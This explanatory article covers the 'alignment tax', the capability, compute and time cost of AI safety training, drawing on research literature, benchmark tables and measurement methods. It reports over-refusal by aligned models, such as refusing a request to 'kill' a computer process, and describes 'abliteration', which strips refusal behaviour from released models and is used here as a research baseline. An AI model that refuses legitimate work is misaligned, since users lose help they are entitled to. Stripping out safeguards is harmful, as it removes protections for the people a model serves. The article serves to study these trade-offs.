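# The alignment tax: what safety measures cost in compute and capability, and how that cost bears on whether they can be deployed

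## What is an alignment tax, and why does its size matter?

An alignment tax is the extra cost of making an AI system aligned, compared with building a similar system without that work (the baseline). Here, a system is aligned if it is trying to do what the people who build and use it want. The cost may be lower capability, extra computing power (compute), money or time. Some authors call this a "safety tax".

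If there is no alignment tax, the aligned system is as capable and cheap as the unaligned one and is ready as early, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. If the tax is total, alignment removes everything that made the system useful, so a developer has to choose between an unaligned system and no system. Most safety measures presumably fall between these extremes. A few have a negative tax, meaning they improve capability or lower cost.

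The size of an alignment tax matters because developers and their customers can choose systems built without the safety method, and a method that works in the laboratory protects nobody if it isn't used. In 2022, OpenAI's researchers described InstructGPT, an early model built to follow instructions. They wanted a procedure without a tax because a tax "incentivizes the use of models that are unaligned but more capable" (quoted in Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax*).

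### How developers make and run a language model

A language model begins as a large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the developer runs a huge quantity of text through the network. The network predicts each next fragment of text, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next fragment more probable. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably give useful responses. Given a question, it may answer it or produce more questions, since lists of questions are also common in text.

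Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. A developer can use it to teach a model a format, a skill or a way of behaving. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a kind of fine-tuning that matters a great deal for the alignment tax. People rank a model's answers by how helpful they are, and the model learns to produce answers that it predicts they will rate highly. According to TIME's profile of Paul Christiano, one of RLHF's principal architects, people can tell the system whether it has done what they want without having to spell out what that is.

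In RLHF, the developer collects prompts like those users write, pays people to write good answers, and fine-tunes the base model on those answers. People then compare pairs or sets of the model's own answers. The developer uses these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer a person would prefer. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, and human evaluators check the results. The same process can teach a model to refuse harmful requests. A model that has learned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones is called a helpful-only model, and it is often a fairer baseline than the base model.

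Developers track capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a scoring rule, such as mathematics questions, programming tasks or passages to translate. The most common evidence of an alignment tax is a drop in benchmark scores after safety training. This evidence is partial because a benchmark covers only the tasks its creators chose to include.

Developers need compute both to train a model and to run it. Training compute is largely a one-off. The finished model uses inference compute each time it runs, and the amount can vary from one answer to the next. A developer can have the model write several answers and keep the best, or let it write out a long chain of thought (working text it produces for itself before answering). Both methods use more compute but usually improve the results.

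Whether a safety measure's cost is one-off or recurs with every answer affects how heavy the tax is. Suppose a measure costs *d* once and *c* for every answer, and the model gives *n* answers over its life. The extra cost per answer is then *d/n + c*. A one-off expense of $10 million, spread over ten billion answers, comes to a tenth of a cent each. But if a monitor doubles the compute used for each answer, that increase doesn't shrink as the model gives more answers.

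### Yudkowsky's claim about time

The idea of an alignment tax predates the term. In February 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that aligning an advanced AI would add significantly to its development time. He was writing for readers who accepted that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, but doubted that giving it a good one would take much longer.

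Yudkowsky claims that, in the ordinary case, a responsible AI project needs at least 50% more serial time than a reckless one, or two more years, whichever is less. Serial time is calendar time spent on steps that must happen one after another, so adding staff can't shorten it. The responsible project hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%, and it ends with an aligned advanced AI. The reckless project cuts every corner it can and ends with an unaligned superintelligence. Both have access to the same ideas about how to make AI capable, and to similar computing resources.

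If the reckless project takes *T* years, the minimum delay is therefore min(0.5*T*, 2) years. A two-year project would take at least three years, and a four-year project at least six. For longer projects, the two-year cap makes the claim more modest than "50%" suggests. A ten-year project would take at least twelve years, which is only 20% longer.

Most of the support comes from engineering. A space probe that nobody can repair after launch needs extraordinary checking beforehand. Rockets would be far cheaper if explosions did not matter. Yudkowsky says NASA has produced almost bug-free code for some projects at a hundred times the usual cost per line. The makers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, had to write less code than larger Linux projects and vet each part of it. In all these cases, the extra time goes into additional components, longer tests, slower approval,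 and rejecting quick solutions that a less careful team could use.

He also listed burdens particular to AI. A careful project might build a separate AI to inspect the first, or require a person to approve every major action, which would limit the whole system to that person's pace. It might keep its code off rented cloud servers. And since nobody knows in advance which part will come close to failing, the project has to strengthen all of them. Yudkowsky doubted that all this could be done quickly. He pointed to the record of software schedules and asked whether a project manager would believe that a critical feature that touches every part of the program and must work the first time would need only 10% more time.

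This is a reasonable prior, but it rests on analogy rather than measurement. Yudkowsky did not time any pair of AI projects, and several of the comparisons are guesses (for instance, that surgeons need at least 50% longer than they would for equally complex work on plants whose loss would be acceptable). The comparisons also come from fields where a single failure is ruinous, so they will be less persuasive to someone who expects AI developers to have many chances to notice and correct mistakes. Results from present-day models can't settle the matter directly either, because the claim is about developing superintelligence, and the benchmark points a chatbot loses are a different quantity.

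### Paying the tax or reducing it

Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, used this cost as a standard for judging research. He observed that it is easy to avoid building an unsafe AI, since one can build a spreadsheet instead, so he focused on how much one has to give up. He wanted alignment methods to be competitive, meaning that an aligned system should be about as efficient and capable as the best system anyone could build by any means. It should not need much more data or computation, or extra engineering for each new field of use, and the alignment method should not rule out particular machine learning techniques.

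Christiano made this more exact. Let *R* be the resources that go into a system and *A(R)* the part that goes to alignment research and running overhead. He would count a strategy as a success if *A(R)/R* falls towards zero as systems become more powerful. *A(R)* itself may keep growing, as long as it grows more slowly than *R*.

One of Christiano's reasons was that researchers can usually tell whether a method is plausibly competitive, but once it is not, they find it very hard to say how far behind it will fall, and easy to assume that the gap will be tolerable. His other reason was that a developer cannot safely adopt an uncompetitive method alone, because the most efficient systems will then come from whoever accepts the most risk. Getting everyone to use the method would require domestic regulation and international agreement, and a country that handicapped its own industry could be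 overtaken by a less cautious one. Christiano conceded that the standard is demanding, but he saw no fundamental obstacle to meeting it, and thought that if there were one, finding out exactly what it was would be useful in itself.

The term came into circulation with a talk Paul Christiano gave in August 2019, the earliest use Wiktionary records, in which he credited the idea to Yudkowsky. He described the tax as the gap between an AI that is robustly trying to do what he wants and one that is competent, "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". He distinguished two ways of dealing with the tax, which are paying it and reducing it. On paying it, *Alignment tax*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions persuading individual actors to bear the cost and helping groups coordinate to bear it together. Researchers can reduce it by making existing algorithms easier to align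 or by advancing a different kind of AI that is easier to align from the start, such as systems whose beliefs people can read and understand.

The two approaches support each other, since a smaller tax requires less persuasion and coordination, but they need different people. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who commented on Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019), noted that much policy work falls under improving the ability to pay, and that Christiano applied the tax to alignment, not competence. Any developer would want work that merely stops a system from making mistakes at its job, and on this view such work does not count towards the tax.

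### Kinds of tax and kinds of competition

A single figure for the alignment tax doesn't show who bears it or when. Leike (2022), who led alignment work at OpenAI at the time, divided the tax into three types in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

A performance tax is a loss of capability, where the aligned model scores lower than the unaligned one on some capability. The first version of InstructGPT had one on some question-answering and translation benchmarks, and OpenAI removed most of it by mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning. Leike preferred to restate such a loss as the extra inference compute that would make up for it. A development tax is the staff time, compute and payment for human feedback that go into aligning the model. For InstructGPT, Leike's "pretty rough guess" was about 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. He added that most of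 the expense did not depend on the model's size, which would make the percentage smaller for a larger model unless the developer chose to spend more on alignment.

A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a finished pretrained model into an aligned one fit for release. OpenAI's RLHF pipeline took about nine months for GPT-3. By late 2022, the company could produce a fairly good model in three months by reusing code and data. Leike warned against assuming that this improvement would continue. Once models do work that people struggle to judge, the old pipeline is no longer adequate and developers need new methods, such as AI-assisted evaluation, which were still being developed.

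Two works from 2020 classify the same costs by how they affect competitiveness. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, distinguished performance (how well a system does the relevant tasks), cost (how much it takes to build or operate) and date (how soon it can exist). Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, distinguished training competitiveness from performance competitiveness. The first is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the training procedure without losing that lead, and the second is whether the finished system would do the jobs that people want advanced AI for.

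| Cost of the safety measure | Leike | Kokotajlo | Hubinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system does some tasks worse | Performance tax | Performance | Performance competitiveness |
| Each use takes more compute | Performance tax, once restated as compute | Cost | No separate heading; at most part of performance |
| Building it takes more staff, data or compute | Development tax | Cost | Training competitiveness |
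| It arrives later | Time-to-deployment tax | Date | Training competitiveness |

Hubinger's scheme is suited to judging whether a leading team would risk using a proposal that nobody has built yet. For example, training an agent by trial and error in a rich simulated world might fail on training competitiveness because such worlds are expensive to run, especially if the features that make them safe also make them harder to simulate. Another proposal repeatedly trains a model to imitate a person who answers questions with the model's help. This could be competitive to train but still fail on performance if hard problems need flashes of insight that a large tree of people consulting one another cannot reproduce.

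The scheme is less useful when a safety method's cost in money and the delay it causes don't rise and fall together. Kokotajlo illustrated this with deliberately simplified futures. In one, the first AI to pass some threshold improves itself so fast that its owners gain a decisive advantage, and a rival system that is twice as capable at half the price loses because it arrives 100 days later. In another, billions of AI agents take over the economy across several decades, so 100 days hardly matter, but a small disadvantage in price or quality has years to accumulate. A slow but cheap safety method would be hopeless in the first future and acceptable in the second. In the discussion of *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo argued that cost and date vary independently across safety methods, in reply to a suggestion that they belong together.

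There is still a case for merging the categories. More training generally improves a model, so a developer can often make up for lost performance by paying to train longer. Lost capability and extra compute can therefore often be measured in money, but this works much less well for delay, because money does not shorten Yudkowsky's serial steps.

### Where the word misleads

An alignment tax differs from an ordinary tax in that no authority sets or collects it, and it often takes a form other than money. Its size depends on the method, the task and the state of research.

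An alignment tax is like the cost of a filter on a factory chimney. The owner pays for the filter, but much of the benefit goes to people downwind. A developer does gain from aligning a model, since customers dislike a model that works against them and accidents are bad for business. But much of the harm from a misaligned model may fall on people who neither built it nor bought it. Suppose a safety measure costs a developer $10 million, saves it $4 million in expected losses, and spares everyone else $50 million. A developer that considers only its own finances will leave the measure out, even though the total benefit is $54 million.

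## How is the cost measured, and compared with what?

Most published figures for the alignment tax measure performance taxes. Researchers state them as points lost on a benchmark, extra inference compute, or training compute, and a few theorists compute a tax rate from the geometry of a model's internal representations. A loss that looks trivial in one unit can look serious in another. The figure also depends on which unaligned model researchers use for comparison, and with some choices the aligned model can show a gain instead of a loss.

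### Points lost on a benchmark

The simplest measure is the score before alignment minus the score after it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the tax this way:

Δ = Φ(before) − Φ(after)

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on safety data and compared its score on a set of general tests, Φ, before and afterwards. A positive Δ means the score fell, which is a tax, and a negative Δ means it rose, which is a negative tax.

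| Test | Before | After | Tax (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 34.18 | 34.18 | 0.00 |
| HHH (helpful, honest and harmless answers) | 88.77 | 88.34 | 0.43 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 73.50 | 72.00 | 1.50 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.33 | 0.79 | 2.54 |
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 64.33 | 57.30 | 7.03 |
| AdvGLUE (language tasks with misleadingly altered text) | 77.55 | 69.48 | 8.07 |

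The average loss of 3.3 points is of little use to a customer who needs the model for one kind of work. On this evidence, the model loses nothing on science questions but 7 points on following exact instructions, which some customers' software depends on.

Equal point drops don't mean equal losses either. The 2.5-point drop on SimpleQA means the model lost about three quarters of its correct answers. Averaging percentage changes would reflect that loss, but a test with a low starting score can dominate the average. Sun and colleagues report an "average gain" of 33.9% for this same training run, which is the mean percentage change over ten tests, four of them safety tests. A single safety score that rose from 16.0 to 64.2 accounts for about 30 of the 33.9 points. They do tell readers to treat the individual scores as the main evidence.

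An alignment tax is also hard to interpret without knowing how much safety improved. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on pairs of better and worse answers. Its score for resisting harmful requests rose from 56.6 to 97.7, while its instruction-following score fell from 67.3 to 41.2. Mixing general-purpose data into the training prevented most of that fall, keeping instruction following at 64.5, but it also eliminated nearly all of the safety improvement, leaving the safety score at 57.3. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, recommends measuring safety, users' preferences and task performance together instead of assuming that alignment must reduce usefulness.

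### Extra inference compute

A drop in a model's score has no obvious monetary value. Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* instead proposes measuring how much more inference compute the aligned model needs to recover its old score. If it needs *T*% more, the tax is *T*%. A developer who knows what inference costs can convert this compute-equivalent cost into money.

Leike's examples use best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model writes *n* answers and the developer keeps the best one. If the aligned model always has to write two answers to match the unaligned model's one, it uses twice the compute, so the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on 10% of tasks and one answer on the rest, total compute is 0.9 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.3 times the original, so the tax is 30%. Leike's post mistakenly gives 40%, as a commenter pointed out, because it counts all four answers as extra, although the unaligned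 model would have written one anyway. In general, if a share *p* of tasks needs *n* answers and the rest need one, the tax is *p*(*n* − 1).

This measure distinguishes between losses that are equal in percentage points. Suppose an unaligned model solves 80% of a set of problems, and two aligned versions each solve 60%. The first version has a 60% chance of solving any given problem on each independent try. With two tries and someone to pick out the correct answer, it solves 1 − 0.4² = 84%, so a tax of 100% is more than enough to recover the loss. The second version always solves the same 60% of problems and refuses the others, so its tax is infinite because more sampling never helps.

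*T* also depends on how the developer spends the extra compute. With a reliable automatic check, such as a program's own tests, the first version needs a second try only when its first try fails. This happens on 40% of problems, so reaching 84% accuracy takes only 40% more compute. Without such a check, a person or another model has to choose between answers, and *T* as Leike defines it leaves out the cost of that person. I would therefore trust the measure more for programming and mathematics than for essays or advice, where there is no easy way to find the best of several answers.

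### Training compute

During pretraining, developers track a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next fragment of text. A safety measure applied then may raise the loss slightly, but the raw difference is hard to interpret because, as *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) explains, cutting the loss from 10 to 9 takes far less data and compute than cutting it from 3 to 2. The tax is therefore usually calculated as the difference in compute between the run with the safety measure and a smaller run that reaches the same loss without it.

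Suppose that reducible loss, the part that better training could remove, is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, an illustrative exponent. If a safety measure raises reducible loss by 1%, the developer needs about 22% more compute to bring it back down, because 1/0.05 = 20 and 1.01^20 ≈ 1.22. A model without the measure would have reached that higher loss with about 82% of the compute.

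The answer depends heavily on the exponent. Making up the same 1% rise in loss takes about 10% more compute if the exponent is −0.10, and about 39% more if it is −0.03. These figures also assume that the 1% refers to reducible loss. Some loss is irreducible, because text is not fully predictable. If total loss is 2.0 and 1.5 of that is irreducible, a 1% rise in total loss is a 4% rise in the reducible part. With the original exponent, recovering it takes 2.2 times the compute.

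Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, use a version of this measure to study models whose dangerous knowledge sits in removable modules. They record an ordinary model's loss about 100 times during training and fit this curve to it:

*L*(*s*) = *A*(*s* + *s*₀)^(−α)

Here *s* is the number of training steps, and the fit determines *A*, *s*₀ and α. They then use the curve to find the step at which the ordinary model reached the modified model's final loss, and divide it by the step the curve gives for the ordinary model's own final loss to get the compute ratio. A ratio of 0.8 means that the modified model is as good as the ordinary one was after 80% of its training. If both kinds of model improve with compute in the same way, closing that gap takes 1/0.8 − 1 = 25% more compute.

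The curve has no floor for irreducible loss, so Roland and colleagues can invert it for any positive loss, even one lower than the ordinary model reached. But the curve also implies that loss would eventually fall to zero, which makes long extrapolations doubtful. They use the same curve for both models' losses, so some of the error in the fit cancels, though presumably less when the two losses are far apart.

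*Beyond Data Filtering* instead compares finished models, fitting a curve to four of them with between 34 million and 254 million parameters. Developers who apply such a curve to a model with hundreds of billions of parameters are extrapolating far beyond that range. The method of reading the curve matters even between the measured points. *LeRoPE* (2026), which uses the same conversion to value an improvement in how models represent word order, warns that drawing straight lines between runs overestimates compute. With the exponent of −0.05 and runs at 1 and 10 units of compute, a straight line would put a loss that corresponds to 3.2 units at 5.7, while a line drawn against the logarithm of compute would put it at 3.3.

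Published compute penalties for pretraining methods are based on how well the model predicts text. This measure is less suitable for fine-tuning, because a model trained to answer questions may get worse at predicting ordinary web text without becoming less useful.

### Which unaligned model?

All three measures need a baseline that differs only in the alignment work, and outsiders can rarely get one.

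The base model is often available, but it lacks much more than safety training, so a comparison with it combines the gains from learning to be helpful with any losses from learning to refuse. Leike reports that human evaluators preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. Against that baseline, the tax on usability is strongly negative. The comparison is fair for someone choosing between the two models, but it can't show whether refusal training by itself made the model worse.

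Researchers can answer that narrower question by comparing the finished model with a helpful-only one, but developers seldom release helpful-only models. These may also differ from the finished model in other ways, such as how much training they received.

Many academic studies add safety training to a released model that already follows instructions. Sun and colleagues define their tax relative to a pretrained model but measure it from the "Instruct" versions of Llama and Qwen. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise uses an instruction-tuned model as its "base" reference. These studies measure only the tax from the added training, because any tax from the original developer's training is already in the baseline.

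An "abliterated" model is a released model whose tendency to refuse requests someone has removed after training. Anyone with access to the model's parameters can make one, but the removal may damage other abilities. If it does, comparing the aligned model with the abliterated one makes the cost of alignment look smaller than it is.

Suppose, with invented scores, that a base model gets 60 on a test, the helpful-only model 72, the finished model 70, and an abliterated copy of the finished model 67. The finished model's tax is then −10 points against the base model, 2 points against the helpful-only model, and −3 points against the abliterated copy.

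### Safety costs across languages

*Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) examines whether safety training burdens speakers of different languages equally. It compares four open models (Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B) with their abliterated versions. The prompts come from three test sets for over-refusal, which is refusing a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. A typical prompt asks how to "kill" a computer process.

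The researchers took 100 English prompts from each set and used GPT-4o to translate them into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. GPT-5-mini judged which answer in each pair was more helpful, seeing every pair in both orders. The "safety cost" is the abliterated model's win rate. A rate of 50% means the judge found the two models equally helpful, and a lower rate means it preferred the aligned one.

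| Model | Cost in English (%) | Average gap to English, other five languages (points) | Gap for answers of similar length | Gap on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 17.5 | +19.3 | +13.3 | +6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.4 | +10.9 | +8.0 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.1 | +0.6 | −0.4 | not given |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.4 | −10.3 | −5.9 | not given |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that speakers of other languages consistently bear a higher cost than English speakers. Their results support this for Gemma and Qwen2.5, but not for Llama, where there is almost no average difference, or for Qwen3, where English has the highest cost. They attribute the Qwen3 result to safety training that takes effect less often outside English. They also say that many languages face a double penalty of weaker protection and higher cost, but for Gemma and Qwen2.5 the safety gain in every language is within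 about 2.5 points of the gain in English.

In the other languages, the costs for Gemma and Qwen2.5 also average below 50%, at about 37% and 39%, so the judge still preferred the aligned models, but by less than in English. Taken literally, the tax is negative in all six languages, but the size of the benefit differs.

That reading assumes that abliteration didn't damage the models, and there is evidence that it did. On ordinary multilingual tests, the abliterated Gemma averaged 62.2 against 66.0 for the aligned version, and the abliterated Qwen3 averaged 65.5 against 69.2. Llama and Qwen2.5 lost less than a point. If a true helpful-only Gemma would have done better than the abliterated one, the cost of Gemma's safety training is higher than the study measured and might be positive.

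Yoon and colleagues defend their baseline for practical reasons. Base models often can't hold a coherent conversation, developers withhold helpful-only models, and outsiders can't retrain the released models without safety data because that data is private. Removing the refusals requires no new training data, so differences in such data can't distort the comparison. For the same reason, they decided against further fine-tuning to repair the damage caused by the removal.

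On the ordinary multilingual tests, abliteration did roughly as much damage in each language as in English, with average differences between 0.6 and 1.9 points depending on the model. On 300 requests that should not trigger any safety behaviour, the gap between languages disappeared for Qwen2.5 and fell to about a third for Gemma. This suggests that most of the gap comes from requests that look dangerous, although some of Gemma's gap must have another cause.

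For the most direct check, they trained two models from Qwen3-8B-Base instead of using abliteration. Both learned from the same 60,000 multilingual examples, mixed with 20,000 more ordinary examples for one model and 20,000 English safety examples for the other. The total amount of training was equal, so the first model is a proper baseline. The cost was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. (They dropped Korean because the small models wrote it too badly.) The cost was also higher in English for the released Qwen3. Gemma and Qwen2.5 showed the opposite pattern, which this check can't confirm because it used only Qwen3.

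The study is better evidence about differences between languages than about the size of the tax in any one of them, because damage that affects all languages equally largely cancels out when they are compared but directly affects the estimate for each language.

### How many questions does it take?

A benchmark is a sample of the questions its creators could have asked, so a model's score depends partly on luck. For a test of *n* questions on which a model gets a share *p* right, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). On 500 questions at 80% accuracy, this is 1.8 points. If two models take separate tests like this, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √2 times as large, or about 2.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 5 points either way, so a measured tax of 2 points is compatible with anything from a 3-point gain to a 7-point loss.

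Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference on each one. Questions that are easy for both models or hard for both produce no difference, so they add no noise to the comparison, which then depends only on the questions where the models disagree.

Suppose alignment lowers the number of correct answers from 400 to 390 out of 500, a tax of 2 percentage points. If the aligned model fails 25 questions that the baseline solved and solves 15 that the baseline failed, the paired standard error is about 1.3 points and the tax is not statistically significant. If it fails 12 and solves 2, the standard error is about 0.7 points and the tax is significant. The overall scores are the same in both cases, so researchers should publish question-level results or at least the paired standard error.

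Pairing doesn't remove the need for long tests. In the 80% example, if the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, Miller's formula requires about 3,100 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point tax. In his own example, which has a 3-point difference and more favourable conditions, he gets 969 questions. That figure seems to be an arithmetical error, because his assumed correlation of 0.5 gives about 727, but either number still means a long test. Having each model answer every question several times also helps, because it averages out the randomness in the answers. Miller calculates that, on a test of 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5.

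A test with related questions is less informative than one with the same number of independent questions. MGSM contains 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. According to Miller, treating these as 2,500 independent questions understates the standard error by almost half, and for a reading test with many questions on each passage, the true error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If so, the true errors are 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones.

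Studies of alignment methods usually compare several models on several tests, which raises the chance of a false positive. With ten independent tests and no real tax, the chance that at least one shows a "significant" change at the usual 5% level is about 40%. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 questions and found that claims about their ranking held up only when the analysis accounted for both the pairing of results on shared questions and the number of comparisons.

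The language study has this problem on a small scale. Gemma's average gap of 19 points is far too large to be chance, but Qwen2.5's gap between Chinese and English is only 5.6 points, based on 300 prompts in each language. If every judgement were a simple win or loss and the prompts were unrelated, the standard error would be about 3.8 points. The real error is probably smaller, because the judge gave graded verdicts and the same prompts were translated between languages, but this gap is still much less certain than Gemma's average.

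A statistically insignificant difference is not enough to show that a method has no tax, since a short test will miss almost any difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses a better procedure, in which researchers decide in advance the largest difference they would consider negligible, then test whether the data rule out a larger one. On the 500-question test with separate samples, even a measured tax of zero would leave a 4-point tax possible.

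None of these calculations accounts for chance differences between training runs. Two runs of the same method, with different random starting points, can produce models of different quality. Roland and colleagues trained most of their models three times for this reason, but had only one run at each of their two largest sizes, 2 billion and 5 billion parameters. Even a precise test of a single trained model may not show the method's usual effect on quality.

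### What the tests can miss

More questions don't help if they are so easy that both models score close to 100%, because even a real difference in ability will barely change the scores. The four aligned models in the language study scored between 90.9% and 92.6% on MGSM, a mathematics test, but between 57.0% and 63.6% on a test of logical reasoning. A study that used only MGSM would find them almost equal. Near the top of the scale, it can help to count errors instead of correct answers, because a fall from 99% to 98% doubles the number of errors, but a harder test is usually better.

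A benchmark can't show much loss if the model's score was already very low. A model that gets 3% of SimpleQA's questions right can't lose more than 3 percentage points, however much factual knowledge the training destroys.

Other losses don't appear because the tests don't measure the affected ability. Ordinary benchmarks contain few requests that look dangerous, so they detect little over-refusal. Tests for over-refusal barely measure whether a model has lost knowledge of chemistry. Accuracy scores also don't measure calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right.

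Counting refusals isn't enough to measure the alignment tax either. On two of their three test sets, Yoon and colleagues found that aligned and abliterated models refused at nearly the same rate in most cases, yet the judge still saw differences in helpfulness. When both models answered, the judge usually based its preference on practical detail and breadth of coverage. In one example, both versions of Qwen2.5 explained how to test a security camera, so a refusal count would show no difference between them. The judge slightly preferred the abliterated version because it also covered camera movement, alarm connections and keeping a record of the results.

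Products can have losses of this kind too. Leike's example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with safety restrictions that made some legitimate uses harder. He counts this as a performance tax, although a test of image quality on permitted requests would not detect it. Competitors with fewer restrictions became more widely used, but Leike cautions that they also differed in other ways.

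Finally, a method can preserve a model's scores but be harder or slower to apply. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes both implementation difficulty and any loss of general capability in a method's safety tax. Sun and colleagues' own technique, which adjusts each training step to protect general abilities, recovered most of the instruction-following score that Qwen2.5 had lost in ordinary safety training. But it also lengthened safety training from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, replacing part of the performance tax with a development tax.

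## Does training on human preferences cost capability or add it?

Training on human preferences has both reduced capability and added to it. In early studies, it made small models worse at many tasks and large ones slightly better, although even a model with 175 billion parameters got worse at reading comprehension and translation. Developers could repair most of those losses with few extra resources. Later work found that the training also made models overconfident and their answers less varied, which accuracy scores don't measure.

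### A prompt before any training

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic began with a measure much lighter than RLHF. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wrote a 4,600-word prompt made up of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. They tested language models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, with and without the prompt. Each model served as its own baseline, which made the comparison fair.

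On two tests of Python programming, the smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, presumably because it confused them, while the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting a missing word, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every model size. But the format of the questions changed Lambada scores much more than the prompt did, so it is hard to draw conclusions from that result. Askell and colleagues warned that stronger interventions might carry a larger alignment tax.

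A prompt takes up space and compute every time the model runs. Context distillation avoids this overhead through one-off training that teaches the model to make the same predictions without the prompt as it would have made with it. Contractors who compared the two versions preferred the prompted one about 53% of the time, so the loss of quality was slight.

### InstructGPT's losses and their repair

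OpenAI then applied full RLHF to GPT-3, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The company hired about 40 contractors and used some 13,000 prompts for written demonstrations, 33,000 for rankings and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. The resulting model was much better at following instructions but did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, with and without solved examples in the prompt.

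| Test | Solved examples? | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | Yes | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| SQuADv2 | No | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reading and reasoning with numbers) | Yes | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP | No | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | Yes | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| French-to-English translation | No | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
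| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | Yes | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| HellaSwag | No | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The last column shows the repair. Ouyang and colleagues mixed ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, so that the model kept practising its original task while it learned the new one. The training maximised the average value of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log[π(*y*|*x*)/π₀(*y*|*x*)]

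plus γ times the average of log π(*z*). Here *r* is the reward model's score for answer *y* to prompt *x*, π is the model in training, π₀ is the model it started from, and *z* is a piece of pretraining text. The β term penalises answers that the starting model would have found unlikely. The γ term rewards the model for predicting pretraining text well.

Both terms keep the model from changing too much, but a larger β did not make up for removing γ. When the researchers turned off the γ term in a 1.3-billion-parameter model and raised β to 100 times its usual value, the lost scores never fully returned and the reward fell significantly. The model apparently needed to keep training on the old text.

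How much of the loss the repair recovered depends on whether the prompt included solved examples. With examples, it recovered all of the loss on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of the loss on DROP and translation. Without them, it recovered only about a seventh of the loss on DROP. Reinforcement learning may not have caused most of that DROP loss, because the score had already fallen to 15.8 in a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned only on written demonstrations. The tax on DROP is more than 12 points when measured against GPT-3, but less than one point when measured against that version.

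Training the final model took 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion operations per second), about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. Mixing in the pretraining text doubled the training time. If compute rose in proportion, the mixing accounts for about half of that 1.6%. If Leike's guess in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* of a 5–20% development tax for InstructGPT is about right, most of that tax came from something other than the final training run.

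### Does the tax shrink as models grow?

Anthropic's results were more encouraging. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to be helpful and avoid harm, then compared their average accuracy on seven benchmarks with that of the base models. The small models' accuracy fell, which the researchers call a "severe" alignment tax. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters were more accurate than their base models when the prompt contained no solved examples, and equally accurate when it did.

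Bai and colleagues found the same pattern in programming. They applied RLHF based on ordinary conversation, with almost no code in it, to models already fine-tuned on Python code. The small models got worse at programming and the large ones got better. They concluded that researchers who study only small models could reach the wrong conclusions about large ones. They expected that the difference was partly because larger models are less prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones.

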